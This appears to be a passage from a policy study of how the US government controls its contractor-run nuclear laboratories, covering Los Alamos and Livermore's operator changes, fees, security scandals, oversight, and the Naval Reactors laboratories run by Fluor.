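The operator can neither publish the result nor drop the order alone, but the government could approve dropping the order much more easily. Publication needs a formal decision under the Atomic Energy Act. As far as the contract is concerned, the order can be dropped if a contracting officer is willing to amend a list, without a vote in Congress or the agreement of the Department of Defense.

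Even then, the Act, the department's regulations and the contract's general duty to protect secrets would still limit what the operator could do with classified information. Only the detailed instructions on how to protect it would disappear. If officials deleted enough orders, the operator would have much more freedom in its daily work, even though the secrecy law and the ownership of the laboratory had not changed.

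The contract therefore protects federal control against the operator, but it does little to protect it against federal officials who want less of it.

### What the operator still controls

The operator hires, trains, promotes and disciplines the staff. It also sets the laboratory's internal policies and helps write its long-term plans. These powers are substantial, but NNSA oversees even small matters. It reviews the operator's plans for pay raises, approves its benefits and limits paid holidays to ten a year. The operator needs permission to spend more than $100,000 on a conference it sponsors, and it must submit a plan for approval before laying off 100 or more people within a year.

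Technical advice is harder for NNSA to control. The laboratory director assesses the condition of the weapons stockpile every year, and the contract protects the people who must give the President or Congress independent technical judgments about it. NNSA's power to remove employees is not supposed to affect their scientific integrity. The government has good reason to want this independence, because advice about whether a warhead works is of little use if advisers are afraid to give bad news.

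The operator's staff also take part in classification. One directive on the 2018 list covers identifying classified information and includes requirements for contractors. The scientists cannot declassify anything, but they have to recognize secrets in their own work. When it is unclear whether a result reveals something about weapon design, an employee of the operator will often give the first opinion.

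This informal influence may matter more than the clauses suggest. The Bell Report's warning about officials who cannot judge technical advice applies here. If the laboratory's experts tell the department that some data is harmless, or that a security rule is blocking important work, the official who signs the decision may have little basis to disagree. The government would still have all its legal powers, but the operator would in practice decide how to use them.

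NNSA also relies on the operator to report on itself. The contract requires Triad to design and run a Contractor Assurance System to check its own performance and find problems. Triad's parent organizations or its board approve and monitor the system. NNSA has access to the system and can still make its own inspections, but one stated benefit of a good system is that the government can reduce some of its detailed oversight. If the system missed a problem, or if managers discouraged staff from reporting one, NNSA might not find out for some time. This concern is more serious because GAO has long found the department's oversight inadequate.

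But most of this influence belongs to the laboratory's scientists, who largely stay when the operator changes. A new operator brings a small group of managers, who at first depend on the existing staff almost as much as NNSA does. If the scientists think a result should remain secret, a new director will find it hard to persuade the department otherwise. The laboratory's informal power may even make a sudden change less likely, since it gives experienced people several ways to resist one.

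The influence also varies with the kind of control. It has almost no effect on ownership, because an operator cannot acquire a building by persuasion. It probably has a modest effect on secrecy, mainly in borderline cases, because the central facts of weapon design are plainly within the Act. It has the most effect on operating direction, because two operators can run very different laboratories under identical security orders, depending on whether managers take the orders seriously and what happens to employees who report mistakes.

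A new operator that wanted looser control would therefore do better to loosen it gradually than to challenge the rules openly at the start. Over several years, it could promote managers who treated security rules as a nuisance and pay less attention to small failures. No single promotion would break the contract, so NNSA would have to notice the change itself, partly through a reporting system that the operator had designed.

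## What changed when the University of California lost sole charge of Los Alamos and Livermore?

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and Livermore alone until 2007, and has shared the work with partners ever since. The new contracts paid much larger fees, moved thousands of people off the university's payroll, and brought in engineering companies to improve the business side. The government still owned the sites and controlled the classified information. Federal officials also supervised daily work more closely, but they had begun doing so while the university was still in sole charge.

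### A spy case and two missing hard drives

In the early 1990s the Clinton administration eased some restrictions on foreign scientists visiting American laboratories. By 1998 Republicans in Congress were calling the policy an invitation to spies, especially Chinese ones. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, assured a congressional committee that no foreign national had access to classified information there. He could not tell the committee that the FBI had suspected a spy in X Division, the laboratory's weapons design group, for at least a year.

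The suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. According to Pelfrey, the FBI told Browne to leave Lee in his job and not to inform other university officials, including the president, Richard Atkinson. Atkinson learned of the case only a day or so before the *New York Times* reported Lee's dismissal in March 1999.

Lee spent 278 days in prison, many of them in solitary confinement. The evidence that he had spied for China was largely circumstantial, and in September 2000 a judge released him, saying that the government's actions had embarrassed the whole nation. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information. Pelfrey thinks that Lee, whether or not he was a spy, had probably committed the most serious security breach at the weapons laboratories in three decades.

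The university's contract required it to follow federal security rules, but it could hardly deal with a suspected breach that the FBI was hiding from the university's president. Investigators blamed both the government and the laboratory. A presidential advisory board under Warren Rudman criticized the laboratories for a long pattern of security lapses and criticized the Department of Energy even more harshly. The department's inspector general identified 19 people at the department and Los Alamos who shared responsibility for mishandling the case.

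Bill Richardson, the Secretary of Energy, invited Browne to breakfast in Santa Fe, arrived with reporters and television crews, and demanded on camera that he fire several laboratory employees. Browne refused. Atkinson eventually disciplined three people, with penalties ranging from letters of reprimand to limits on their job assignments. Because the university employed the staff, a cabinet secretary could only press it to punish them, whereas Triad's contract lets the government order an employee off the work.

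Richardson had more success with the security rules. He restricted foreign visits further and extended lie-detector testing to thousands of laboratory employees. Atkinson's advisory council objected that the tests often implicate innocent people and would discourage talented scientists from joining, but the department had already decided. Secrecy thus became stricter while the university still had sole charge of both laboratories.

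In June 2000 Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives holding classified nuclear weapons information had disappeared while a wildfire was forcing the laboratory to close. Staff found them two weeks later behind a copy machine. The Department of Energy then proposed to take all responsibility for security at Los Alamos and Livermore away from the university, but Congress did not support the idea.

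The university kept its contracts despite these failures. Billy Tauzin, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, said in the committee's *Review of the University of California's Management Contract for Los Alamos* (2003) that Richardson extended them in January 2001, two days before a new administration took office. A purchasing scandal finally brought in other bidders.

### The purchasing scandal

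In the summer of 2002, rumors spread that Los Alamos employees were misusing laboratory purchase cards. The university sent a team to investigate in November. On its first day, the team learned that managers had just fired two employees who had contacted the department about irregularities. Both were former police officers hired to professionalize the laboratory's investigations. The team also found more than 250 audit recommendations that managers had not acted on. Browne resigned at the end of the year, and 17 other employees lost their jobs, left management or moved to different work. Atkinson appointed George Nanos, a retired vice admiral, as director.

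The sums were smaller than the headlines suggested. Pelfrey reports that auditors checked 170,000 transactions from almost four years and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that the contract might not allow. The most notorious purchase, a $30,000 Ford Mustang, was a car salesman's fraud against the laboratory, and neither the money nor the car changed hands.

The inspector general's findings were more serious than the account given by Pelfrey, who works at the university. The inspector general questioned more than $14 million that Los Alamos had charged the department, which seems to cover a wider range of costs than the card purchases. He also found poor controls over laptops that held classified information. The bad bookkeeping was therefore a security problem too, because a laboratory that loses track of such laptops cannot be sure where its classified information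 is.

### What officials wanted to fix

On 30 April 2003 Spencer Abraham, Richardson's successor, announced that other organizations could bid for Los Alamos when the university's contract ended in 2005. In his memorandum, published in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), he blamed the university for "systemic management failures" but praised its science and urged it to compete. He also directed that any competition include provisions to retain the existing workforce and its habits of scientific skepticism and peer review. Employees' pension benefits would be fully protected if the university lost.

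Abraham therefore wanted better management of largely the same laboratory. Linton Brooks, the acting head of NNSA, explained the reasons to a House subcommittee the next day. He testified that the university had supervised science and security but neglected business systems, and that NNSA had checked narrow measures in the contract without looking at the laboratory as a whole. Neither had asked whether the Lee case and the missing hard drives pointed to wider management problems. Brooks also blamed a culture at Los Alamos of exalting science and looking down on business practices. He expected that culture to be the hardest thing to change, whoever ran the laboratory.

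Brooks opposed ending the contract early. He thought the university had responded forcefully once the problems became known, and that an early change would disrupt the work without improving management. He also rejected a proposal to hire one contractor for science and another for business, because the director would then answer to two organizations.

Members of the subcommittee were less patient. James Greenwood, the chairman, thought that 60 years without a competitor had lulled the university into "irresponsible complacency". Peter Deutsch, the senior Democrat, complained that the university had drafted its own performance standards for 2003, and that only one of their 40 objectives dealt with business controls. Brooks replied that NNSA had avoided giving each area a fixed weight so that evaluators would judge the laboratory's overall performance.

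Livermore had its own problems, including delays and cost overruns on a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, but its contract came up for competition because of a broader change in policy. In late 2003 Congress barred the department from spending that year's money on five laboratory contracts that had never faced competition unless the Secretary decided within 60 days to open them to bids. The five were Los Alamos, Livermore and three laboratories with mainly civilian work, according to the department's guidance to its contracting staff (Department of Energy, 2004). Abraham complied in January 2004 and added five more contracts of his own choosing. According to Government Executive's *Energy to open more nuclear lab contracts to competition* (2004), the law had given him little choice.

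Neither Abraham nor Brooks made looser secrecy a stated aim, and Congress was pressing for tighter security. The subcommittee wanted better protection for classified computers. Los Alamos and the university had come closest to arguing for more openness, when Browne defended foreign visits and Atkinson's advisers opposed mass lie-detector tests, but neither was asking to declassify weapons data. A bidder who promised to relax security would probably have had little chance.

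### The new operators

The department required anyone who wanted to manage Los Alamos or Livermore to have a partner to run the business side. It also raised the fee to attract private companies. The university was reluctant to compete because it had always described its role as a public service. In a 2004 poll, its faculty supported staying by three to one, but only about a quarter wanted to share management with an industrial partner. Despite these reservations, the university decided to bid.

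In December 2005 the department chose Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a company formed by the university, the engineering firms Bechtel National and Washington Group International, and the nuclear manufacturer BWX Technologies. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the contract was for seven years, and LANS could earn up to 13 more through good performance.

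Livermore followed in May 2007. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors safety at the weapons sites, reported that NNSA had issued its final call for bids in July 2006 and received them by late October (DNFSB 2007). The winner, Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), had the same four members as LANS, plus Battelle. The Los Angeles Times' *Consortium wins contract to run Livermore lab* reported that LLNS beat a group led by the defense company Northrop Grumman with what officials considered a better proposal and a lower bid. An NNSA official quoted in Physics Today's *LLNL contract* (2007) said the university was the lead partner at Los Alamos, while Bechtel would lead at Livermore.

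LANS lost Los Alamos in 2018. This time the university bid with Battelle and Texas A&M, while Bechtel joined Purdue University in a rival team. The university's team won as Triad National Security, so the university kept a share in running the laboratory after all three of its commercial partners in LANS had lost theirs.

| Laboratory | Operator | Members at the start | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
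| Los Alamos, 1943–2006 | University of California | The university alone | Under $10 million in the final years |
| Los Alamos, 2006–2018 | LANS | University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Washington Group | About $60 million |
| Los Alamos, since 2018 | Triad | University of California, Texas A&M, Battelle | Up to $44.6 million in the first year |
| Livermore, 1952–2007 | University of California | The university alone | Up to $4.3 million in the final year |
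| Livermore, since 2007 | LLNS | University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Washington Group, Battelle | About $40 million |

#### Were these really changes of operator?

People disagreed at the time about what had changed. When LLNS won the Livermore contract, Secretary of Energy Samuel Bodman announced in the Department of Energy's *DOE Selects Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC to Manage its Lawrence Livermore* (2007) that the laboratory would have a new contractor for the first time. UCLA's student newspaper reported the same news under the headline "Control of lab given to UC".

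Bodman was right about the contract, since the university no longer held it alone, and at Livermore another member took the lead. But the university had a share in each new operator and still does. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026), a university representative chaired the LLNS board in 2025.

Companies can also join or leave an operator without any competition. LLNS, the company that holds the Livermore contract, has kept the same name since 2007, but Washington Group's place in it passed to URS, another engineering company, and later to Amentum. Battelle now takes part as a subcontractor.

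These handovers are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a completely unfamiliar organization takes over a weapons laboratory. Sandia is a better test, because Martin Marietta, a defense company that later became part of Lockheed Martin, entirely replaced AT&T there in 1993. Los Alamos and Livermore only show how far a government can change a laboratory's management, finances and legal employer while keeping one familiar partner and most of the staff.

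### Fees, taxes and pensions

The clearest change was a rise in fees. When the university ran the laboratories alone, it earned less than $10 million a year from each, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Under the new contracts, the yearly fee rose to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore. NNSA told the council's study committee that it had raised the fees to attract industrial bidders.

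Some early estimates were higher. The Vindicator's *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab* put the Los Alamos contract at $512 million over seven years, or about $73 million a year, perhaps because that was the most LANS could earn. The most Triad could earn in its first year was about a quarter below the council's $60 million figure for LANS.

A larger fee gives NNSA more money to withhold, but it can also make poor performance profitable. In its last year at Livermore, the university performed well and earned $3.96 million, 92 percent of the fee available. NNSA still paid LLNS $15.8 million for its "Unsatisfactory" first year, four times what the university had earned.

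LLNS probably received more than that. An NNSA manager at Livermore told the study committee that 30 percent of the operator's fee was fixed and 70 percent depended on performance. The $31.9 million available for 2008 is almost exactly 70 percent of the $45.5 million yearly fee reported when LLNS won the contract, so the company may also have received a fixed payment of nearly $14 million.

Profit was a new motive at both laboratories, because Bechtel and the other companies had shareholders or owners who expected a return. Triad, which has no commercial members, partly reversed this at Los Alamos in 2018, but its award fee still gives it a financial incentive.

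LANS also had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, from which the university had been exempt as a public body. The federal government contributed another $30 million to the pension funds at each laboratory. The study committee estimated that the new contracts affected the laboratories' budgets by a total of roughly $100 million a year.

Nobody could measure the cost precisely. The committee estimated it at $70 million a year for Livermore alone, but the laboratory's director, George Miller, put the increase in overheads at $130 million. These figures are about 6 and 11 percent of the $1.15 billion that the department gave Livermore for science and engineering work in the 2010 fiscal year. Even the lower estimate was a serious loss to the laboratory. The increase in the fee explains only about half of that $70 million.

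The cost to taxpayers was probably smaller. NNSA's Livermore office reported that lower government payments into the university's pension system offset much of the increase in fees and pension costs. But the government kept these savings, while the laboratory had to cover the new expenses from its own budget.

### Staff and directors

The handovers gave the scientists a new employer but left the workforce largely the same. In 2005 Los Alamos had about 8,000 university employees and 3,000 contract workers. When LANS, a private company, took over, the university employees moved to it and received different retirement and health benefits. The same happened at Livermore a year later, under a different company. Many employees believed they were worse off, and the National Research Council's committee agreed that the abrupt change had hurt laboratory personnel.

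Few scientists and engineers left voluntarily. Livermore laid off staff after LLNS took over, but apart from these cuts the committee found no increase in turnover. A senior scientist at Los Alamos estimated that about 4 percent left each year, and a Livermore manager said turnover there had peaked at around 5 percent. Recruitment was more mixed. For one Livermore manager who hired computing specialists, the share of candidates who accepted an offer had fallen from 98 percent to 80 percent by the time of the study. Competition from companies such as Google may explain part of the drop. At Los Alamos, the program for recent PhD graduates was larger than ever.

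The first director under LANS, Michael Anastasio, came from the same job at Livermore, the university's other weapons laboratory, according to UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins*. Livermore kept George Miller as director when LLNS arrived. Triad brought in more experience from outside the university's laboratories by appointing Thomas Mason, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Battelle helps to run.

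### Ownership, secrecy and daily direction

The government kept ownership of the laboratories through all three handovers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory still described itself as government-owned and contractor-operated after LLNS arrived. Both laboratories remained FFRDCs and continued to design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos prepared to produce more plutonium pits around the time Triad arrived, but the government made that decision, and any operator would have had to carry it out.

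The law on nuclear secrets also stayed the same. NNSA's *New LANL Contract Documents* lists an appendix of directives in the 2005 contract, so LANS, like Triad later, began work under a set of federal orders. The larger changes in security practice had come earlier, when the Clinton administration eased the rules on foreign visitors and Richardson tightened them after the Lee case. The federal government made both decisions, and neither coincided with a change of operator.

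Daily direction of the laboratories did change, starting well before 2006. James Watkins, who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, sent inspectors known as Tiger Teams to the laboratories. At Lawrence Berkeley, a mainly civilian laboratory that the university also ran, 61 inspectors stayed for five weeks and wrote a 700-page report, though they found no serious violations of environmental or safety rules. Under the performance-based contracts of 1992, the university proposed the standards and the department had to agree to them, but in practice the department often ignored every evaluation except its own. The university president's office had once managed its part in the laboratories with one scientist and a secretary, but Pelfrey reports that it came to need more than 20 people.

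NNSA reorganized its own supervision in December 2002. Until then, an office in Albuquerque had judged business practices at Los Alamos while a local office judged other work. Brooks removed a layer of management and made the local office responsible for all federal oversight of the laboratory. His reasons were unrelated to the purchasing scandal, and the change came more than three years before LANS took over.

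The trend continued under the new contracts. By 2013 laboratory staff were spending more time collecting approvals, including permission to work from home, buy office supplies or bring in visitors who lacked security clearances. The study committee warned that the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories was becoming "dysfunctional". It partly blamed declining federal trust in the laboratories, and thought scientists were becoming more reluctant to take risks. NNSA said it watched closely without interfering, but staff at all three weapons laboratories felt it increasingly told them which tasks to do.

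Many people at Los Alamos and Livermore blamed the new contracts for these problems. The committee disagreed, mainly because many of the worst problems also existed at Sandia, where the operator had not changed since 1993. This is good evidence that the handovers were not the main cause, though it does not rule out a smaller effect. The scandals that led to the handovers may also have made NNSA more cautious everywhere.

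### Did the laboratories run better?

The evidence on science is fairly reassuring. The study committee had heard fears that operators would pursue their award fees at the expense of research, but when it asked for examples and interviewed dozens of scientists and engineers, nobody gave it a specific case. The three directors also convinced it that they still put the public interest first. The committee warned, however, that a very high fee or badly chosen criteria could damage research in future. Typically no more than a tenth of the performance fee depended directly on the quality of science and engineering.

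This finding is limited because the committee relied heavily on interviews, and a manager who had let the fee influence a research decision would have had little reason to admit it. The new contracts were also only a few years old. The committee's finding on money is firmer. The contracts added costs that the laboratories had to absorb, which left less for science and engineering.

Security problems also continued. Los Alamos had another breach in 2006, the year LANS took over. *Control of lab given to UC* (Indravudh, 2007) lists it among the problems at laboratories the university managed. The department still chose the university's team for Livermore in May 2007.

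The worst failure under LANS came in February 2014, when a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository closed for an extended period. NNSA had created the new contract partly to improve operations, and the industrial partners were supposed to prevent this kind of operational failure.

It was one of several lapses that damaged the laboratory's safety record. According to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018), LANS also had three years of unsatisfactory ratings, so NNSA decided that the contract would end in 2017. NNSA later kept LANS on while it finished choosing a new operator for Sandia and then prepared to hand Los Alamos over to Triad.

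Losing the contract was probably a much heavier penalty than any single cut in the fee. LANS could have stayed until 2026, so it lost about eight years of possible work, worth close to half a billion dollars at roughly $60 million a year. Bechtel and the other companies left, but the university, which had been the lead partner in LANS, returned as a member of Triad. The threat of competition may therefore discipline an operator's members less than it seems to, as long as they can join another team.

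After two changes of operator, Los Alamos is still stronger in science than in management and operations. NNSA's latest *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave Triad 98 percent of the fee for science in fiscal year 2025, but 85 percent for the goal that covers safety, waste and other site operations. Evaluators found weaknesses in work planning and in coordination across the site. Brooks had likewise praised the laboratory's science and criticized its management in 2003. Both of Triad's scores are good, though, and the gap may simply reflect that running plutonium facilities is harder than meeting research goals.

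### When the contracts end

NNSA exercised all five option years in Triad's contract to run Los Alamos at once in December 2022, almost a year before the original term ended (NNSA, 2022). This extended the contract to 31 October 2028. It gave the laboratory stability, but NNSA gave up the chance to decide each year whether Triad deserved another year.

The Livermore contract ends on 30 September 2031, and NNSA can extend it to 30 September 2032. The University of California reported that NNSA signed the extension to 2031 on 21 November 2024. HigherGov's *DEAC5207NA27344*, a copy of the federal procurement record last changed in June 2026, also gives the 2031 date. The Department of Energy's July 2026 contract table instead gives September 2026, the same date as in its April 2023 edition, so the department evidently did not update the entry after the extension.

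NNSA extended the Livermore contract without inviting other bids. HigherGov's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024) summarizes NNSA's reasons and values the extension at about $26.2 billion. NNSA thought a new operator would probably raise costs and put important weapons work at risk, and it didn't expect a competition to bring meaningful improvement. That is plausible, given what the 2007 change cost Livermore. But NNSA could not know what rival bidders would have offered, and the same reasoning could justify keeping almost any operator that performs reasonably well.

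The extension is part of a wider plan. Six of NNSA's eight management and operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. NNSA worried that holding so many competitions at once would overwhelm its staff and leave bidders short of good managers, so it plans to hold one every other year. It began in 2024 with Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, where the new contract could last 20 years. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina was due to follow in 2026 and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in 2027.

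The timetable has already slipped. In August 2026, NNSA extended the existing Savannah River contract by a year, to September 2027, while it evaluated proposals (NNSA, 2026).

NNSA provisionally plans to hold the next competition for Livermore in fiscal year 2032 and for Los Alamos in 2038. The Los Alamos date depends on a review of whether competition would improve cost or performance, and the Secretary of Energy would have to approve any extension. If NNSA keeps to these dates, LLNS will have run Livermore for about 25 years without facing another bidder, and Triad will have run Los Alamos for nearly 20.

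## Did the naval reactor laboratories follow the same course?

The companies that founded the two naval reactor laboratories no longer run them. General Electric began running Knolls, near Schenectady, New York, in 1946, and Westinghouse began running Bettis, near Pittsburgh, in 1948. Fluor, an engineering company, now runs both. This makes them a better test of state control under changing operators than Los Alamos and Livermore, where the University of California still has a share in each operator.

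The federal government continued to own Bettis and Knolls, direct their work and keep it secret when their operators changed. But in the 1950s it chose to release much of its naval reactor technology, which became the basis of civilian nuclear power. Westinghouse ran Bettis both before and after the release.

### From the founders to Fluor

Knolls began under a contract between General Electric and the Manhattan Project to help separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, according to Naval Nuclear Laboratory's official history, *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)*. General Electric also worked on civilian power there, but by the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had turned the laboratory to submarine propulsion, with General Electric still operating it.

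General Electric stopped running Knolls in 1993 because it sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, and the contract to run Knolls went with it. The law firm Lipsitz Ponterio's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* also dates the handover to 1993 and notes that Martin Marietta became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995. A federal contract cannot pass to another company unless the government agrees, so officials had a say in the change even though a business deal prompted it.

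Westinghouse lost Bettis in a competition. It had held the contracts for 50 years without facing another bidder, according to *Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, Inc* (1998), GAO's ruling on the dispute that followed. By 1998 Westinghouse had bought the broadcaster CBS, taken its name and put its industrial businesses up for sale. It still bid for Bettis through a new subsidiary, against five other companies.

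Bechtel won with a technical score of 357, against 283 for the Westinghouse subsidiary, although it asked for a fee of $79 million and Westinghouse for only $58.4 million. The pending sale counted against Westinghouse, because it could not guarantee that an unknown buyer would respect the laboratory's independence. The sale probably didn't decide the result, since the evaluators also marked Westinghouse down for an underfunded pension plan and for leaving a fatal accident out of its safety record. GAO rejected the protest in December 1998, and Bechtel took over early the next year.

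The government then merged the two laboratories' contracts. NNSA's *Bechtel Marine Propulsion Selected to Manage Bettis and Knolls* (2008) announced that a Bechtel subsidiary had won an open competition and would start on 1 February 2009. Bechtel kept Bettis and took over Knolls from Lockheed Martin. Bechtel (2008) valued the five-year contracts at $6 billion, and the journalist Daniel Garrun reported that options could raise this to $9.7 billion. The two laboratories stayed technically independent of each other and continued to give separate engineering advice.

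Fluor replaced Bechtel on 1 October 2018, after another competition.

| Change | Old operator | New operator | Reason | Director of Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolls, 1993 | General Electric | Martin Marietta | Corporate sale | Bruce DeMars, 1988–1996 |
| Bettis, 1999 | Westinghouse (renamed CBS) | Bechtel | Lost a competition | Frank Bowman, 1996–2004 |
| Knolls, 2009 | Lockheed Martin | Bechtel | Merger of the two contracts, then a competition | Kirkland Donald, 2004–2012 |
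| Both, 2018 | Bechtel | Fluor | Lost a competition | James Caldwell, 2015–2024 |

Each change of operator came in the middle of a director's term, so the new operator had to deal with an admiral who already knew the laboratory and would probably still be in charge several years later.

### What passed to Fluor in 2018

The Navy received two offers for its part of the work (Leone, 2018, *Fluor Taking Over Naval Nuclear Laboratory Oct. 1, Under Big New Contracts*). *Navy Triggers Options on Fluor's Nuclear Propulsion Contract* (ExchangeMonitor, 2021) lists Fluor and Bechtel as the only bidders. Six companies had competed for Bettis alone 20 years earlier. The threat of replacing an operator is weaker when so few other companies want the job.

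Fluor's two contracts, one with the Department of Energy and one with the Navy, were worth an estimated $30 billion over ten years if the government used every option, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) announcement *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018). The Department of Energy contract accounts for $17 billion, in two five-year terms of $8.5 billion each. Most of the money pays for running the laboratories, and a small part is Fluor's profit.

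The transition began on 12 July and lasted a little under three months. NNSA set aside $250,000 for it in the energy contract, compared with $12.4 million for Triad's transition at Los Alamos that year. The Navy's contract may have covered other costs, but the gap still suggests that Naval Reactors expected a new parent company to change very little.

Fluor was new to the laboratories when it took over managing Bettis and Knolls, along with a training site at West Milton, New York, and an Idaho facility that handles used naval fuel. The existing staff stayed on under the new employer. The energy contract names Thomas D'Agostino as Fluor's responsible corporate official. He had run NNSA from 2007 to 2013, so he knew the government's side of the arrangement very well.

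The sites themselves still belong to the Department of Energy. Fluor also did not get two businesses on which the naval program depends:

- **Propulsion components.** Bechtel (1999) bought two naval propulsion divisions from CBS soon after it took over Bettis, and it kept this work when it lost the laboratories. Two months after Fluor arrived, Carlson (2018), in *Bechtel awarded over $1.2B in nuclear propulsion contracts*, described Bechtel's components company as the sole supplier.
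- **Reactor fuel.** A subsidiary of BWXT, a nuclear manufacturer, makes the fuel in Erwin, Tennessee. McMiler (2026), in *Navy Taps BWXT for $189M Naval Reactor Fuel Contract*, reported its latest order in October.

Naval Reactors can therefore replace the laboratories' operator without disturbing the supply of fuel and machinery. Its sole suppliers are much harder to replace than a management company.

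Fluor's contract with the Department of Energy ends on 30 September 2028. Fluor announced in 2023 that the government had used the five-year option, and the department lists no further options. The Navy has used one-year options for its own contract. It added $2.41 billion in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Fluor Unit Gets $2.41 Billion Navy Contract Modification* (2026). The government will have to hold another competition or negotiate an extension within the next two years.

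A corporate sale could also have brought another change, since Fluor was considering selling its government contracting business as recently as 2019. Its energy contract requires written approval before it can replace the subsidiary that runs the laboratories. The 1998 contract terms for Bettis were stricter on paper, because the parent had to own every share of the subsidiary and could not transfer any without permission. But GAO thought such guarantees did not fully protect the laboratory's independence if the parent's business passed to a new owner.

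### How Naval Reactors directs the work

Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, built the naval reactor program from the late 1940s and led it until 1982. He held jobs in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at once, so he could approve the Navy's requests to the Commission himself.

President Reagan made this arrangement permanent in Executive Order 12344, which took effect on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover left. Under the order, one person directs the program in both departments for an eight-year term. The President must approve the appointment, and the two secretaries can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. The director has direct access to both secretaries and directly supervises Bettis and Knolls. A naval officer who takes the job is nominated for the rank of full admiral.

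In 1984 Congress passed a law keeping the order in force until a later law changed it. Unlike most executive orders, it therefore cannot be canceled by a President alone. When Congress created NNSA in 1999, it made the director of Naval Reactors one of the new agency's deputy administrators and preserved the powers set out in the order. Naval Reactors became part of NNSA but kept its separate chain of command to the Navy.

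Most directors have served about the full eight-year term, much longer than a Secretary of Energy usually stays. An exception was Admiral John Richardson, who left after less than three years to become the Navy's most senior officer.

#### Technical decisions

Rickover wanted his headquarters to make the important technical decisions. The laboratories studied a problem and recommended an answer, which his engineers in Washington questioned and then either approved or sent back. The federal representatives he posted at the laboratories, shipyards and main suppliers reported directly to him. Naval Reactors still works broadly this way. A federal field office near Bettis administers Fluor's energy contract.

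The submarine *Seawolf* shows how far this control could go. General Electric strongly preferred liquid sodium as a coolant, and its engineers at Knolls designed the submarine's reactor to use it. *Seawolf* went to sea in the 1950s, but the sodium plant gave persistent trouble, and Rickover had it replaced with a pressurized water reactor of the type developed at Bettis. Knolls then had to give up sodium and work on water-cooled reactors because its federal customer preferred them.

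This approach addresses the Bell Report's concern about officials who cannot judge a contractor's advice. Naval Reactors has enough engineers of its own to argue with the laboratories about details, and the arrangement depends on keeping those engineers.

#### Keeping the parent company out

In the 1998 competition, the government gave most weight to "independent technical judgment", meaning the laboratory's ability to give Naval Reactors unbiased advice. Bidders had to promise that the parent company would take part in running Bettis only as far as its financial and legal duties required. They also had to say whether managers' bonuses would depend on the parent's profits or share price.

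Federal officials expected the managers to think about the work rather than the parent company's profits. A fixed fee helped, because the government set both the estimated costs and the fee percentage, so the managers at Bettis could do almost nothing to increase their parent's profit. Fluor's fee also comes from a formula, and the company accepted only half of what the formula would otherwise give.

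The government also checked small purchases. At Bettis it had to approve subcontracts above $25,000 if it was paying the subcontractor's costs, or above $100,000 if the price was fixed. When the laboratory bought from another part of its parent company, it had to treat that part as an outside supplier and generally invite other bids. Naval Reactors did not ask the 1998 bidders to estimate the cost of running Bettis, because it controlled most of the costs and thought it understood them better than the bidders did.

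Bechtel had little experience running research on the scale of Bettis, but the evaluators treated this as only a minor weakness. They wanted a company that could manage an existing organization. The engineering knowledge was already in the laboratory and at headquarters.

### Secrecy beyond classified information

Much of the design of a naval reactor is Restricted Data, whoever holds the contract. The Navy adds a category called naval nuclear propulsion information, which covers the design, manufacture, testing, operation and repair of the propulsion plants on nuclear-powered ships, whether or not the information is classified. Even the unclassified part is generally open only to American citizens who need it for their work. A Bettis engineer could not post the repair manual for a propulsion plant's pump online or show it to a foreign colleague, even if it contained nothing classified. Scientists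 at Los Alamos have more freedom, because much of their unclassified research is open.

NNSA's contract with Fluor has separate clauses on protecting unclassified propulsion information and on releasing information to the public.

The public learns little about the contracts either. When the Navy hired Fluor, its public notice included a standard statement that the Navy gives no completion date or other additional information for naval propulsion contracts (reproduced in HigherGov, a contract database). A notice about Bechtel's components company in MarineLink's *Bechtel Inks Navy Deal* (2002) has nearly the same wording. The Department of Energy is more open about its half of the work. Its contract page, *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, lists most parts of Fluor's contract, including the attachment on binding directives. The index in Department of Energy (2009) lists a nine-page attachment with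 the same title in Bechtel's contract.

Leaks are still possible. In 2021 the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who had tried to sell secrets about the Virginia-class submarine's reactor to another country. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data and was sentenced to more than 19 years in prison. Toebbe was a federal employee with a clearance, so tighter control of the laboratories' operator would not have stopped him.

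### How submarine technology became civilian power

A pressurized water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid while carrying heat from the core. The heat then boils separate water, and the steam drives a turbine. Bettis developed this design for the *Nautilus*, which in 1955 became the first submarine to run on nuclear power. Most civilian nuclear power stations now use the same basic design.

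A canceled warship reactor linked the two. In the early 1950s Westinghouse and Naval Reactors were working on a larger plant for an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration canceled it in 1953 to save money, and the Atomic Energy Commission turned the project into a civilian power station at Shippingport, northwest of Pittsburgh. The Commission put Rickover in charge, and Bettis designed the reactor.

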